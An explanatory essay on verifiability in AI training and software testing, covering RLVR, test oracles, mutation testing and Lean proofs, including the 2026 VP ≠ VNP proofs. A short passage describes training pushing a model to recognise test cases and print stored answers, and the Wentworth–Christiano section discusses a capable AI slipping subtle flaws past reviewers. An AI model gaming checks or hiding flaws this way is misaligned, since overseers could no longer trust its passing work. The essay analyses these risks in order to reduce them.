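# Making hard-to-verify tasks checkable: tests, proxy metrics, harnesses and AI training

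## What makes a task easy or hard to verify?

Software engineers spend much of their time turning questions of judgement, such as "does this program work well?", into checks that a computer can run. They write tests, choose measurements that stand in for quality, and build software that runs the tests and measurements automatically. Since about 2024, AI companies have also used such checks to train language models, by letting a model attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that pass. Models have improved fastest in fields that already had many such checks, especially mathematics and programming. How widely this training can be used depends partly on which tasks people can already check and how many others they can make checkable.

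Suppose students have to write a function that takes a list of meeting times and returns the smallest number of rooms that can hold them all. A teacher would need hours to grade forty submissions by reading them, because every student has solved the problem differently and one wrong line is easy to miss among fifty correct ones. The teacher could instead work out the right answers for twenty lists in advance, including awkward ones (an empty list, or two meetings where one starts the minute the other ends), and have a computer run every submission on all twenty. Grading then takes seconds. The practice site LeetCode works this way. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei uses it as an example of a more general approach, which is to research a task beforehand so that every later check is quick.

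The program that runs the twenty lists is a checker, meaning any automated procedure that takes a piece of work and returns a verdict or a score. The teacher wants to know whether the submission gives the right answer for every possible list, and that is the ground truth. Nobody can run every possible list, so the checker measures a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the ground truth. In this case the proxy is the number of right answers out of twenty. The proxy can differ from the ground truth in either direction. A submission that handles all twenty lists but miscounts when a meeting runs past midnight gets a false pass, and one that computes correctly but prints "2.0" where the answer key has "2" gets a false fail. A task is hard to verify when nobody can judge its results quickly, cheaply and reliably by an agreed standard.

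In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any reliable check can supply the scores. *What is RLVR?* (Kyars, 2026) lists task outcomes, feedback from running code and formal validation. RLVR appeals to AI companies because it scales. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that when humans grade the attempts, a model gets only as many as the company can pay graders for, and hard tasks need specialist graders. With automatic grading, the main limit is computing power.

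A checker used for training must itself be checked. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires each training task's checker, R, to reject E₀, the state of the computer before the agent has touched it, and accept E\*, a state in which the task is known to be complete. In symbols, R(E₀) = 0 and R(E\*) = 1. A checker that accepted any change to the computer would still pass this test, so *UI-Mate* adds a second stage, which stress-tests each checker to see whether it captures the written instruction or only agrees with one reference solution.

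### Wei's and Karpathy's conditions

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It comes with a bolder prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good;
- speed: a check takes a few seconds;
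- scalability: many checks can run at once;
- low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality closely;
- continuous reward: solutions to one problem can be ranked by how good they are, beyond a bare right or wrong.

Wei's evidence is that AI systems have so far solved most of the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that researchers proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also remarks, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI could have failed or succeeded. "Law" also overstates the claim, since nobody has a unit for measuring the proportion. Still, as a rule of thumb about where training is easy, it fits what has happened in mathematics and code.

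Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, reached a similar view in *Verifiability* (2025) by asking whether an AI can practise a task. Practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that each attempt can start from the same place; efficient, so that the AI can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Karpathy contrasts this with 1980s computing, when the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could specify the steps, as in bookkeeping. Training requires a way to score the result, but nobody has to specify the steps.

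The table shows where the two lists agree and differ on four tasks. The first three tasks are Wei's examples. The verdicts are rough.

| | A sudoku | The facts in an essay | A new diet | The look of a web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Mostly, claim by claim | Yes, once someone fixes which health outcome counts | Only for plain faults |
| Speed | Milliseconds | Minutes to hours | Years | Seconds, for a human glance |
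| Scalability | Yes | Only with automated search | Barely: every trial needs participants | Not with human raters |
| Low noise | Yes | Fairly, since sources can be wrong | No, since people differ | No, since tastes differ |
| Continuous reward | Not naturally | Yes, the share of true claims | Yes, the size of the effect | Roughly, from comparisons |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient | Yes | Writing is, checking is not | No | Yes |
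| Rewardable | Yes | In part | Only by a proxy, such as a blood test | Only for function and fixed rules |

Having a definite answer and being easy to check are different properties, though Toner often saw people confuse them when the first models trained this way appeared. The diet question has an objective answer but meets almost none of the other criteria. The web page is the reverse, because an AI can produce a thousand versions in a morning but no fact settles which is best. Whether a reaction will produce a particular chemical has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must meet a list of formal constraints has no single right answer, yet anyone can check whether a poem meets them.

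Even sudoku lacks one of Wei's properties, because a finished grid is either right or wrong. One could count the rows, columns and boxes without a repeated digit, but a grid can score well on that count and still be far from the solution. Wei instead averages over many puzzles, so a model that solves 30 of 100 scores 0.3 and can improve to 0.31. Averaging doesn't help when every attempt fails, because the score stays at zero. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) describes giving a single research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years of progress. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing for a check to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. Some tasks that people call unverifiable may just be too hard for the models available at the time.

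Karpathy's first two conditions suggest that being able to verify solutions is not enough to build an RL environment, which is a task packaged with a place to attempt it and a checker. Wei treats the two abilities as equivalent, and computer use is the best counterexample. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop, but a thousand copies of the agent cannot all practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). He proposes that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that many attempts can run in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time. AI companies can build imitation copies of Gmail or Slack for this, but doing so takes a lot of labour. Patel offers this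 difficulty as one underrated reason for the slow progress in computer use up to that point, alongside a shortage of good image and video data in training. The example therefore shows that the distinction is real, but not how much of the delay it explains.

### Why a task can be hard to verify

*Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on measuring AI capabilities, says a task may be hard to evaluate because its goal is unclear, or because the goal is clear but it is hard to check whether it has been met. Engineers can help much more in the second case.

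Tasks are often hard to verify simply because checking them takes a lot of work. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, even though each step is straightforward. Preparation reduces this work. If an author (human or AI) must cite a source for each claim, the checker has much less searching to do, and an answer key reduces checking a competition mathematics problem to comparing two numbers. Sometimes preparation helps with only some answers. In Wei's example, where the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones settles many answers, but obscure names must still be looked up. In principle, engineering can remove this difficulty, but in practice the preparation is worthwhile only if enough attempts share it.

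Delay is harder to deal with. The diet takes years to show its effect, and Dwarkesh lists building a business, winning a court case and winning an election as other outcomes that arrive late and that nobody can rerun. An engineer can measure an early proxy instead, such as cholesterol after six weeks, but the proxy may not predict the outcome well. An engineer can also use old cases whose outcomes are already on record. This works well for forecasts, since a checker can score a prediction about a past trial immediately. It works badly for actions, because the trial record shows the result of the strategy the lawyers chose and provides no direct evidence about one they never tried.

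Some tests would give quick results but are too dangerous to run. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly, but may kill them if the drug fails. Experiments in a petri dish are safe, but may not predict what happens in a body. Some tasks allow a gradual move from safe to direct feedback. An AI that trades shares can start with a pretend account and move on to a real one, with losses that a company can survive. Griffin is concerned with research on keeping superhuman AI under control, where the fully direct test is to deploy such a system and see whether a catastrophe follows. Simulators and small trials help only as far as their results carry over to real conditions, and engineering can't guarantee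 that they do.

Averaging more ratings reduces random error, but not an error that all the raters share. If single ratings of a web page scatter around its true quality with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* independent ratings has standard deviation σ/√n, so halving the random error takes four times as many raters. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) reserves the term "fuzzy tasks" for work that has no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On such tasks, a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong answer. Correcting the shared error requires an independent way to find the right answer, which these tasks usually lack.

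When the goal itself is unclear, it matters a great deal whether the standard exists somewhere unwritten or does not exist at all. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this distinction a mathematical form. Let X be the request that a model receives and Y the output that would count as correct. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the output is before anyone reads the request, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the request removes. Their ratio, R\* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), is a ceiling on how reliable any model can be, whatever its size, because a model sees only the request and processing cannot add information that the request lacks. The shortfall splits into two parts:

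1 − R\* = δᵣ + δᵤ

The resolvable gap δᵣ comes from information that exists but nobody supplied, such as the rest of a codebase or a client's taste in style. The subjective gap δᵤ comes from information with no fixed value, because the right output depends on the reader or the culture of the time. A task is "fully verifiable" if both gaps are zero, as with a formal proof; "ideally verifiable" if only the resolvable gap is nonzero, as with a medical diagnosis; and "unverifiable" if the subjective gap is nonzero, as with a short story.

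On this account, engineering can deal with an unwritten standard. Someone interviews the client or the senior engineer and writes down what they look for, and δᵣ shrinks. When people really disagree about the standard, someone has to choose whose preferences the work should meet. No web page design is correct if it must please everyone, but a page for one named client has something closer to a correct design, because the designer can find out what that client prefers. Narrowing the task this way makes it checkable, but checking the result doesn't show whether the narrower task is still the one people cared about.

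Majumdar supports the theory with scores from existing benchmarks. On most writing benchmarks the leading models have similar scores, well below full marks, while on the mathematics benchmarks where the leading models score similarly, the top scores are near perfect. A subjective gap would produce this pattern, but so would inconsistent graders, so it is suggestive at most. The three classes also leave out cost and time. A diagnosis that needs ten more years of tests counts as ideally verifiable, though it is of little use for training a model this year. The economics writer Benjamin Todd argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (December 2026) that verifiability is only a matter of degree, and that the standard training methods work on less verifiable tasks but take longer. That seems right when the obstacle is expense, delay or random noise, but it fits less well when competent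 judges would keep disagreeing however long they had.

Work is also harder to verify when its maker is trying to get bad work past the checker. A student who has seen the twenty test lists can write a program that recognises them and prints the stored answers. Training can push a model to do the same without the model intending it, because training reinforces whatever passes. Engineers can make cheating harder by keeping some tests secret or paying a second party to look for flaws, but a more skilled maker can still get subtler flaws past them. How serious this problem is depends on whether checking work is generally easier than making it.

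### Is checking easier than making?

Everyday experience suggests that checking work is easier than doing it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that choosing the smartphone you prefer is much easier than building one, and Toner, a self-described terrible designer, can still tell a good logo from an amateur one. AI researchers call this difference a "generation-verification gap". Much of the hope for supervising AI on hard tasks depends on this gap, because people who could check only work they could do themselves would be of little use in supervising more capable AI.

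John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, attacked the generalisation in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Many people take the intuition from the mathematical class NP, which consists, roughly, of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Saying that checking is easier than solving for problems in NP amounts to saying that checking is easier where checking is easy. Wentworth then gives a case that runs the other way. Writing a computer program that eventually halts is trivial: a program that prints one word and stops will do. Verifying that an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* recounts, that no procedure can decide the question for every program. (If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applied the procedure to itself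 and then did the opposite of whatever it predicted.)

Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, replied that the person who asks for the work need not accept everything that comes back. If a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a worker might return one of 6.0000001 inches. Checking its height would take very fine instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, anyone who wants a program that halts can reject every program that doesn't obviously halt. Another commenter described a checker that accepts only programs with no loops or recursive calls, so it never passes a program that runs forever.

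This checker produces false fails because it rejects every program with a loop, and nearly every useful program has one. This approach therefore works best where there are many good solutions and some are easy to check, and worst where the only good solution is opaque. Asking the maker for evidence reduces false fails. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who receives only the product may need an enormous amount of computation to factor it and confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the maker also supplies the primes, the check is quick.

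The dispute is partly about words. In the ordinary comparison, maker and checker face the same given problem, and the maker must solve it. In the halting example, the maker may choose any program at all, which is far easier. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared finding true statements about what a given program does with soundly checking proposed ones (with no false passes). They showed that the two problems are equivalent when the range of possible statements is finite, and that finding is strictly harder when the range is infinite. Checking is therefore never harder in that setting, although Turing's kind of limit applies to both.

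The remaining disagreement is about deception. Wentworth argues that checking becomes hard when a checker must work for all inputs, especially when an adversary picks the input. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error, and writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure. An adversary can also exploit the policy of sending work back by looking for work that seems obviously fine to the reviewer but isn't. Christiano agrees about security but replies that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough for delegating to AI. A second AI can also help the reviewer. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but once the second AI has pointed it out, the reviewer can usually confirm it easily, if necessary by carrying out the attack.

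As evidence, Christiano cited entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In the entries he had looked at, a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody had pointed it out. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples even if they were common, so a shortage of known ones proves little. Christiano proposed looking for intermediate cases, flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm after someone points them out. That would be a fair test. Small contest programs written by humans are weak evidence about what a more capable AI could hide in a large program.

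Another commenter raised a problem that is probably more practical. A reported flaw is easy to confirm, but users want to know that no flaws remain, and a reviewer who can be trusted only when reporting a problem can't assure them of that. Similarly, in the meeting-room exercise, a single wrong answer proves that a submission is faulty, but a submission that gets twenty answers right could still fail on the next list.

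## How can software be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

The teacher in the meeting-room exercise could work out twenty answers in advance because the lists were short. Testers of many programs can't do this. Suppose a company writes a route planner that gives the length of the shortest drive between any two of the 100,000 junctions in a rural county. For one pair of farms it prints 43.7 km. Nobody can confirm that by hand, and the company would have had little reason to write the program if anyone already had the answers.

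A test oracle is whatever tells a test what the correct output is, and the difficulty of getting one is called the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues from 2015, describes it as a bottleneck for the rest of test automation. Researchers had by then worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but a million generated inputs are of little use if a person must check every output.

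The survey defines the problem with two functions. Let *a* be a record of a program's inputs and outputs. The ground truth G(*a*) is true when that behaviour is right, and the oracle D(*a*) is true when the test accepts it. An oracle is sound if D(*a*) implies G(*a*), so it never passes wrong behaviour, and complete if G(*a*) implies D(*a*), so it never fails right behaviour. In general no oracle can be both. Many are also partial, meaning they return no verdict on some behaviour. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner therefore treats oracles as heuristics that help testers decide but sometimes point to the wrong decision.

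A route planner that crashes is faulty whatever the right distance was, so a test can use crashes as an oracle without any knowledge of roads. To catch a planner that runs without crashing but prints the wrong distance, engineers need information about correct behaviour, and their methods differ mainly in where they get it. The methods below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, though a good set of tests usually combines several.

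### Stored answers and earlier output

The simplest source of right answers is a person who works out a few cases, as the teacher did. For the planner, one case could be a small map where the direct road from A to C is 9 km and the way through B is 7 km. This would catch a planner that always picks the direct road. Stored examples work best when their author knows where programs tend to go wrong. In 2016 Google released Project Wycheproof, a collection of more than 80 test cases for cryptographic software, many built around known attacks, and reported that the tests had uncovered more than 40 security bugs. Stored examples miss cases their author didn't think of, and somebody has to be able to work out each answer.

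When nobody knows the right answer, an engineer can save what the program prints today and compare later output with it. This is snapshot testing, a form of regression testing. The planner's developers could save its answers for 10,000 pairs of farms on the real map and rerun the same pairs after every change to the code. They would need only a version that works well enough to keep. The Rust programming language's maintainers use a similar tool called Crater, which builds and tests the packages in Rust's public registry with both the current compiler and a proposed new one. Packages that work with the current compiler but fail with the new one often reveal a mistake in the new compiler before its release.

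A snapshot detects change, which may or may not be an error. If the planner overlooks a bridge when the snapshot is taken, the snapshot contains the wrong distances, and fixing the fault makes the test fail. Someone must then review each difference and decide whether to approve the new output. When a small change alters thousands of saved lines, people are tempted to approve them all unread, and if they do, the test no longer catches errors.

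### Comparison with another program

When nobody knows the right output, testers can compare a program's output with that of a second version. Barr and colleagues describe early work by Davis and Weyuker, who proposed writing this version independently, with a different team or in a different programming language, and running both on the same inputs. Davis and Weyuker called the second version a pseudo-oracle. If the outputs differ, at least one version is wrong. Engineers now usually call the technique differential testing.

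The best-known success of differential testing is Csmith, a tool from the University of Utah that writes random programs in C. Nobody knows in advance what each program should print, but Csmith avoids constructs whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so there is only one correct output. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for one that printed a different number from the others. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reported that they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested had at some point accepted a valid program and silently produced wrong code.

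Agreement between programs is weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of a bug, because both programs may contain the same mistake. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested how often this happens in a 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written separately. Across a million test inputs, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Yang and colleagues, however, never saw a majority of compilers agree on a wrong answer, perhaps because many compiler bugs are in optimisations that each team designs for itself. Having separate authors therefore helps, but how much depends on the task. An AI model that writes both versions could easily make the same mistake in both.

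If engineers already trust one of the two programs, they call it a reference implementation and treat any disagreement as an error in the other. Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, describes an AI system that translated Google's compression library Zopfli, about 3,000 lines of C, into Rust. The tests compared the translation with the original on 1,000,000 inputs. Jain's thesis also covers LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems that pairs a reference solution with a program for generating inputs, so its maintainers can create new tests without working out the answers themselves. The established C compiler GCC can also serve as the reference for a compiler written by AI agents. Tests of this kind miss any bugs that the new program shares with the reference, and they report an error when the new program corrects one.

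The route planner has no predecessor to copy, but its developers can write a slow, exact solver to test it against. The solver lists every route that visits no junction twice, adds up the length of each and keeps the shortest. If ten junctions all have roads to one another, there are 109,601 such routes between any two of them, which a computer can check in well under a second. With twenty junctions there are about 17 quadrillion, so the solver is too slow for the whole county. But its code is short enough for a colleague to check by reading, and it can supply the right answers for thousands of small random maps.

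### Relations between outputs and properties of random inputs

On the full map the developers can still check whether the planner's answers fit together. Write d(A,B) for the distance it reports from A to B, and suppose every road in the county is two-way. Then, for any junctions:

- d(A,B) = d(B,A), because a driver can follow the same roads back;
- d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C), because going through B is one way to get from A to C (mathematicians call this the triangle inequality);
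- closing a road never makes any distance smaller, because it adds no new routes.

Checks like these, which relate the outputs of several runs of one program, are called metamorphic testing. The tester needs to know whether and how the answer should change when the input does. Vu Le, Mehrdad Afshari and Zhendong Su applied the idea to compilers in 2014. They ran a program on some input, noted which lines never executed, and deleted some of those lines. The shortened program should print the same thing on that input, so a different output means the compiler has a bug. The method needed no second compiler for comparison and led to 147 confirmed bugs in the compilers GCC and LLVM. In most of these, the compiler produced wrong code without reporting an error.

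Property-based testing extends this to any general statement about a program. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced it in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell. The engineer writes a property that should hold for every input, and the tool tests it on hundreds of random inputs. When one breaks the property, QuickCheck looks for a smaller input that also breaks it, so the engineer may be able to study a map of three junctions instead of three hundred.

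Programmers were writing down such properties before QuickCheck existed. Barr and colleagues give an example from DAISTS, an early system for testing data structures. A stack is a pile of items in which "push" adds an item on top and "pop" removes the top one. Pushing an item and then popping should restore the original stack. But if the stack has a size limit and is already full, the push does nothing and the pop removes an old item, so the property must allow for that case. When a test contradicts the property, either the program or the property may be wrong, and the engineer has to find out which.

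Hughes's company turned about 3,000 pages of an industry standard into QuickCheck properties and used them to test car software from several suppliers for Volvo. The tests found more than 200 problems, over 100 of them in the standard itself, where it was ambiguous or contradicted itself. People had read those pages many times without having to state exactly what each rule required.

A program's output can have several properties of correct answers and still be useless. For example, a planner that always prints 0 satisfies all three relations on every map, because the distance is the same in both directions, 0 is no greater than 0 + 0, and closing a road leaves every distance at 0. Comparing it with the exact solver reveals the fault on the first small map. The table shows the results of the four checks for this planner and for four less obvious faults, given enough test cases.

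| Faulty planner | Same both ways | Triangle inequality | No shrinking on closure | Exact solver, small maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Gives the straight-line distance, ignoring roads | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Chooses the route with the fewest roads, and the shortest of those | Passes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Marks one two-way road as one-way when loading the county map | Caught | Passes | Passes | Passes |
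| Starts again from 0 after 65,535 metres | Passes | Caught | Caught | Passes |

The exact solver misses the last two faults because neither occurs on small maps. The 65,535-metre limit is a realistic hazard, since that is the largest whole number that fits in 16 bits of computer memory. Suppose C is 65 km from A, and B lies 5 km further along the only road. The planner correctly gives 65,000 metres for A to C, but the 70,000 metres from A to B exceeds the limit, so it prints 4,464. Going from A to C through B then appears to take 4,464 + 5,000 = 9,464 metres, less than the direct journey, which violates the triangle inequality. The relations can reveal this fault because they can be checked on the real map, where the solver can't run.

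Engineers can sometimes find properties that only the right answer satisfies. Let the planner list the distance d(*v*) from one farm *s* to every junction *v*, and suppose that every road has a positive length and that some route leads from *s* to each junction. A checker then needs to go over the map only once, to confirm that

- d(*s*) = 0;
- d(*v*) ≤ d(*u*) + *w* for every road of length *w* from *u* to *v*;
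- every junction *v* other than *s* has a road from some *u* for which d(*v*) = d(*u*) + *w* exactly.

Adding up the inequality along any route from *s* to *v* shows that no route is shorter than d(*v*). The equality lets the checker step back from *v* through smaller and smaller distances until it reaches *s*, so a route of exactly that length exists. The listed distance is therefore the shortest. The checker has confirmed 100,000 answers that nobody knew beforehand. It would still miss the one-way road in the table if it loaded the map with the planner's faulty code. For many programs, nobody has found a set of conditions this complete.

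### How strong is a set of tests?

The table was easy to fill in because somebody had already thought of the faults. For real software, engineers need a way to estimate how many unknown faults their tests would catch. The usual measure is code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. Low coverage shows that the tests could miss faults, since a test can't find a fault in code that never runs. High coverage is much less informative, because a test that requests 10,000 routes and never checks the answers can run every line of the planner. The summary of UKRI's *Explorative Test Oracle Generation*, a publicly funded British research project, also criticizes the usual coverage measures for ignoring the oracle.

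Mutation testing measures both parts of a test, the inputs and the oracle. A tool makes many copies of the program and plants one small fault in each, for example by changing a plus to a minus or deleting a line. It then runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests detect, leaving out changes that make no difference to the program's behaviour:

mutation score = faults detected / (faults planted − harmless changes)

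Suppose the tool plants 50 faults in the planner and the tests detect 39. Of the 11 they miss, 4 turn out to be harmless. One of these replaced "shorter than" with "no longer than" where the planner compares two routes. This can change which of two equally long routes it picks, but not the distance it returns. Excluding the harmless faults, the score is 39/46, or about 85%. The other seven missed faults are more useful to the developers than the score. If one of them makes the planner return 0, and the tests consist only of the three relations, the developers can see that they need a check on the size of the answer.

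The method is slow because the tests must run again for each planted fault, and people have to inspect some changes by hand because no procedure can identify every harmless one. It also assumes that tests which catch planted faults catch real ones. René Just and colleagues tested this assumption in 2014 on 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Tests that detected more planted faults also tended to detect more real ones, even when coverage stayed the same. About 73% of the real faults resembled planted ones closely enough that tests which caught the planted faults would tend to catch them too. The tool could not have planted many of the rest. For example, if the planner's programmers forgot that the county has a ferry, the program contains no line about ferries for the tool to change.

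Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes, also in 2014, generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large programs and found that coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with effectiveness among sets with the same number of tests. They measured effectiveness with planted faults, so their result depends partly on the assumption that Just and colleagues tested. Together, the two studies still give good reason to prefer the mutation score where a team has the resources to compute it. Weak tests are common even where much depends on them, and some benchmarks for AI models have had tests that accept wrong programs.

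### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every input, including those that no test would have tried. The engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and proves that the program meets it. A proof assistant is software that checks such a proof step by step. Lean, now the best-known proof assistant, began in 2013 as Leonardo de Moura's project at Microsoft for proving code correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. Mathematicians later started using it for their own theorems.

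A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic, a few axioms and earlier results. The check is the same however the proof was found, so an untrustworthy author can do no harm at this stage. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) rely on this in their work on cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation. Their tools translate working Rust code into Lean, where a library of definitions supplies the mathematics that the code should match. AI systems then search for the proofs, and the kernel rejects wrong ones, though these still waste time.

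Csmith provides some of the best evidence that proof works in practice. One of the compilers in the Utah study was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct with another proof assistant, Coq. Csmith initially found wrong-code bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. After the developers fixed them, Csmith found no more in about six years of processor time, while every other compiler kept failing. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* lists other software verified this way, including operating systems and cryptographic libraries.

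The main obstacle has been labour. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, notes that even experts find these proofs slow and error-prone to write. A proof on paper can skip steps that readers will accept as obvious, but a Lean proof must justify every step. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes formalising a short classic proof about randomised algorithms. Its clever part, an argument about probabilities, was not too hard for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to formalise. The harder part was showing that a computer can combine some strings of bits and run a fast test on each in a reasonable amount of time, a step so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of an earlier account. AI is quickly reducing this labour. Before Fortnow had published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a much harder result in the same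 area.

Making proofs easier to produce does not make the specification right. An engineer might specify a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two items out of order, and Lean will accept the proof. If the engineer also requires the output to contain the same values as the input, a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 still passes, because both lists contain only the values 1 and 3. To be right, the specification must require each value to appear as many times in the output as in the input. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a wrong specification "specification risk" and leave responsibility for it with people.

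A correct specification may also cover less than readers think. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a joint effort to verify all the core chips of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. The following May, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* how a bug had still appeared in the system. The proofs had established strong properties of certain parts of the system, but users depend on all of it.

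### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

The same question arises for mathematical theorems, where AI-written Lean proofs became common in 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, opens with a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *n* is at least 3 and all four are natural numbers. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but its kernel would reject any attempted proof.

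A misstatement that makes a theorem false is thus fairly safe, because it blocks the proof. One that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because the proof still goes through. Sometimes the mismatch between the Lean code and the paper is easy to see. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems among them that came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

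The proof that VP ≠ VNP, from November 2026, shows what checking a harder statement involves. The problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger *n* × *n* table, both add up products that take one number from each row and column, and the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. An algebraic circuit computes such polynomials using only additions and multiplications, and can reuse any intermediate result. The class VP contains the families of polynomials whose degree, number of variables and smallest circuit size all grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. VNP contains the sums, over exponentially many cases, of polynomials in VP. The determinant is in VP. The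 permanent is in VNP, and Valiant conjectured that it is not in VP.

An internal Claude model at Anthropic proved Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports the main result, that the permanent of an *n* × *n* table needs circuits of size at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c* > 0. No fixed power *n*ᵏ is enough, because *n*ᵏ equals 2^(*k* log *n*), with logarithms to base 2, and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows every multiple of log *n*. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, describes a 70-page paper with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI released its own proof within four hours. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, and also comes with a Lean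 version. He regards a Lean proof as a much higher standard of certainty than journals normally ask for.

To confirm that the Lean theorem is Valiant's conjecture, someone has to read its definitions of circuit, size, VP and VNP. If the definition of a circuit left out the reuse of intermediate results, the theorem would apply only to a more limited kind of computation. It would still be true, and Lean would accept a proof of it, but it would be weaker than the conjecture. The number system matters too. Where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A Lean statement that the permanent is hard over every field (roughly, every number system that allows division) would therefore be false and impossible to prove. The Anthropic paper does cover every field, but its argument needs a different polynomial when 1 + 1 = 0, as the Chinese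 technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) notes.

According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026), only AI had compared the Lean text with the conjecture by 25 November, two days after the release, while human experts concentrated on the mathematics. Lowengrub, who had worked on the problem as a graduate student, had by 29 November read both companies' results and written an explanation, *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* (2026), that starts from the standard definitions and goes through the argument. This is good evidence that the argument reaches the intended theorem, but following a paper does not check the Lean definitions. The two formal versions from rival companies add further support, as a second compiler does in differential testing, but in both cases a shared mistake could go unnoticed.

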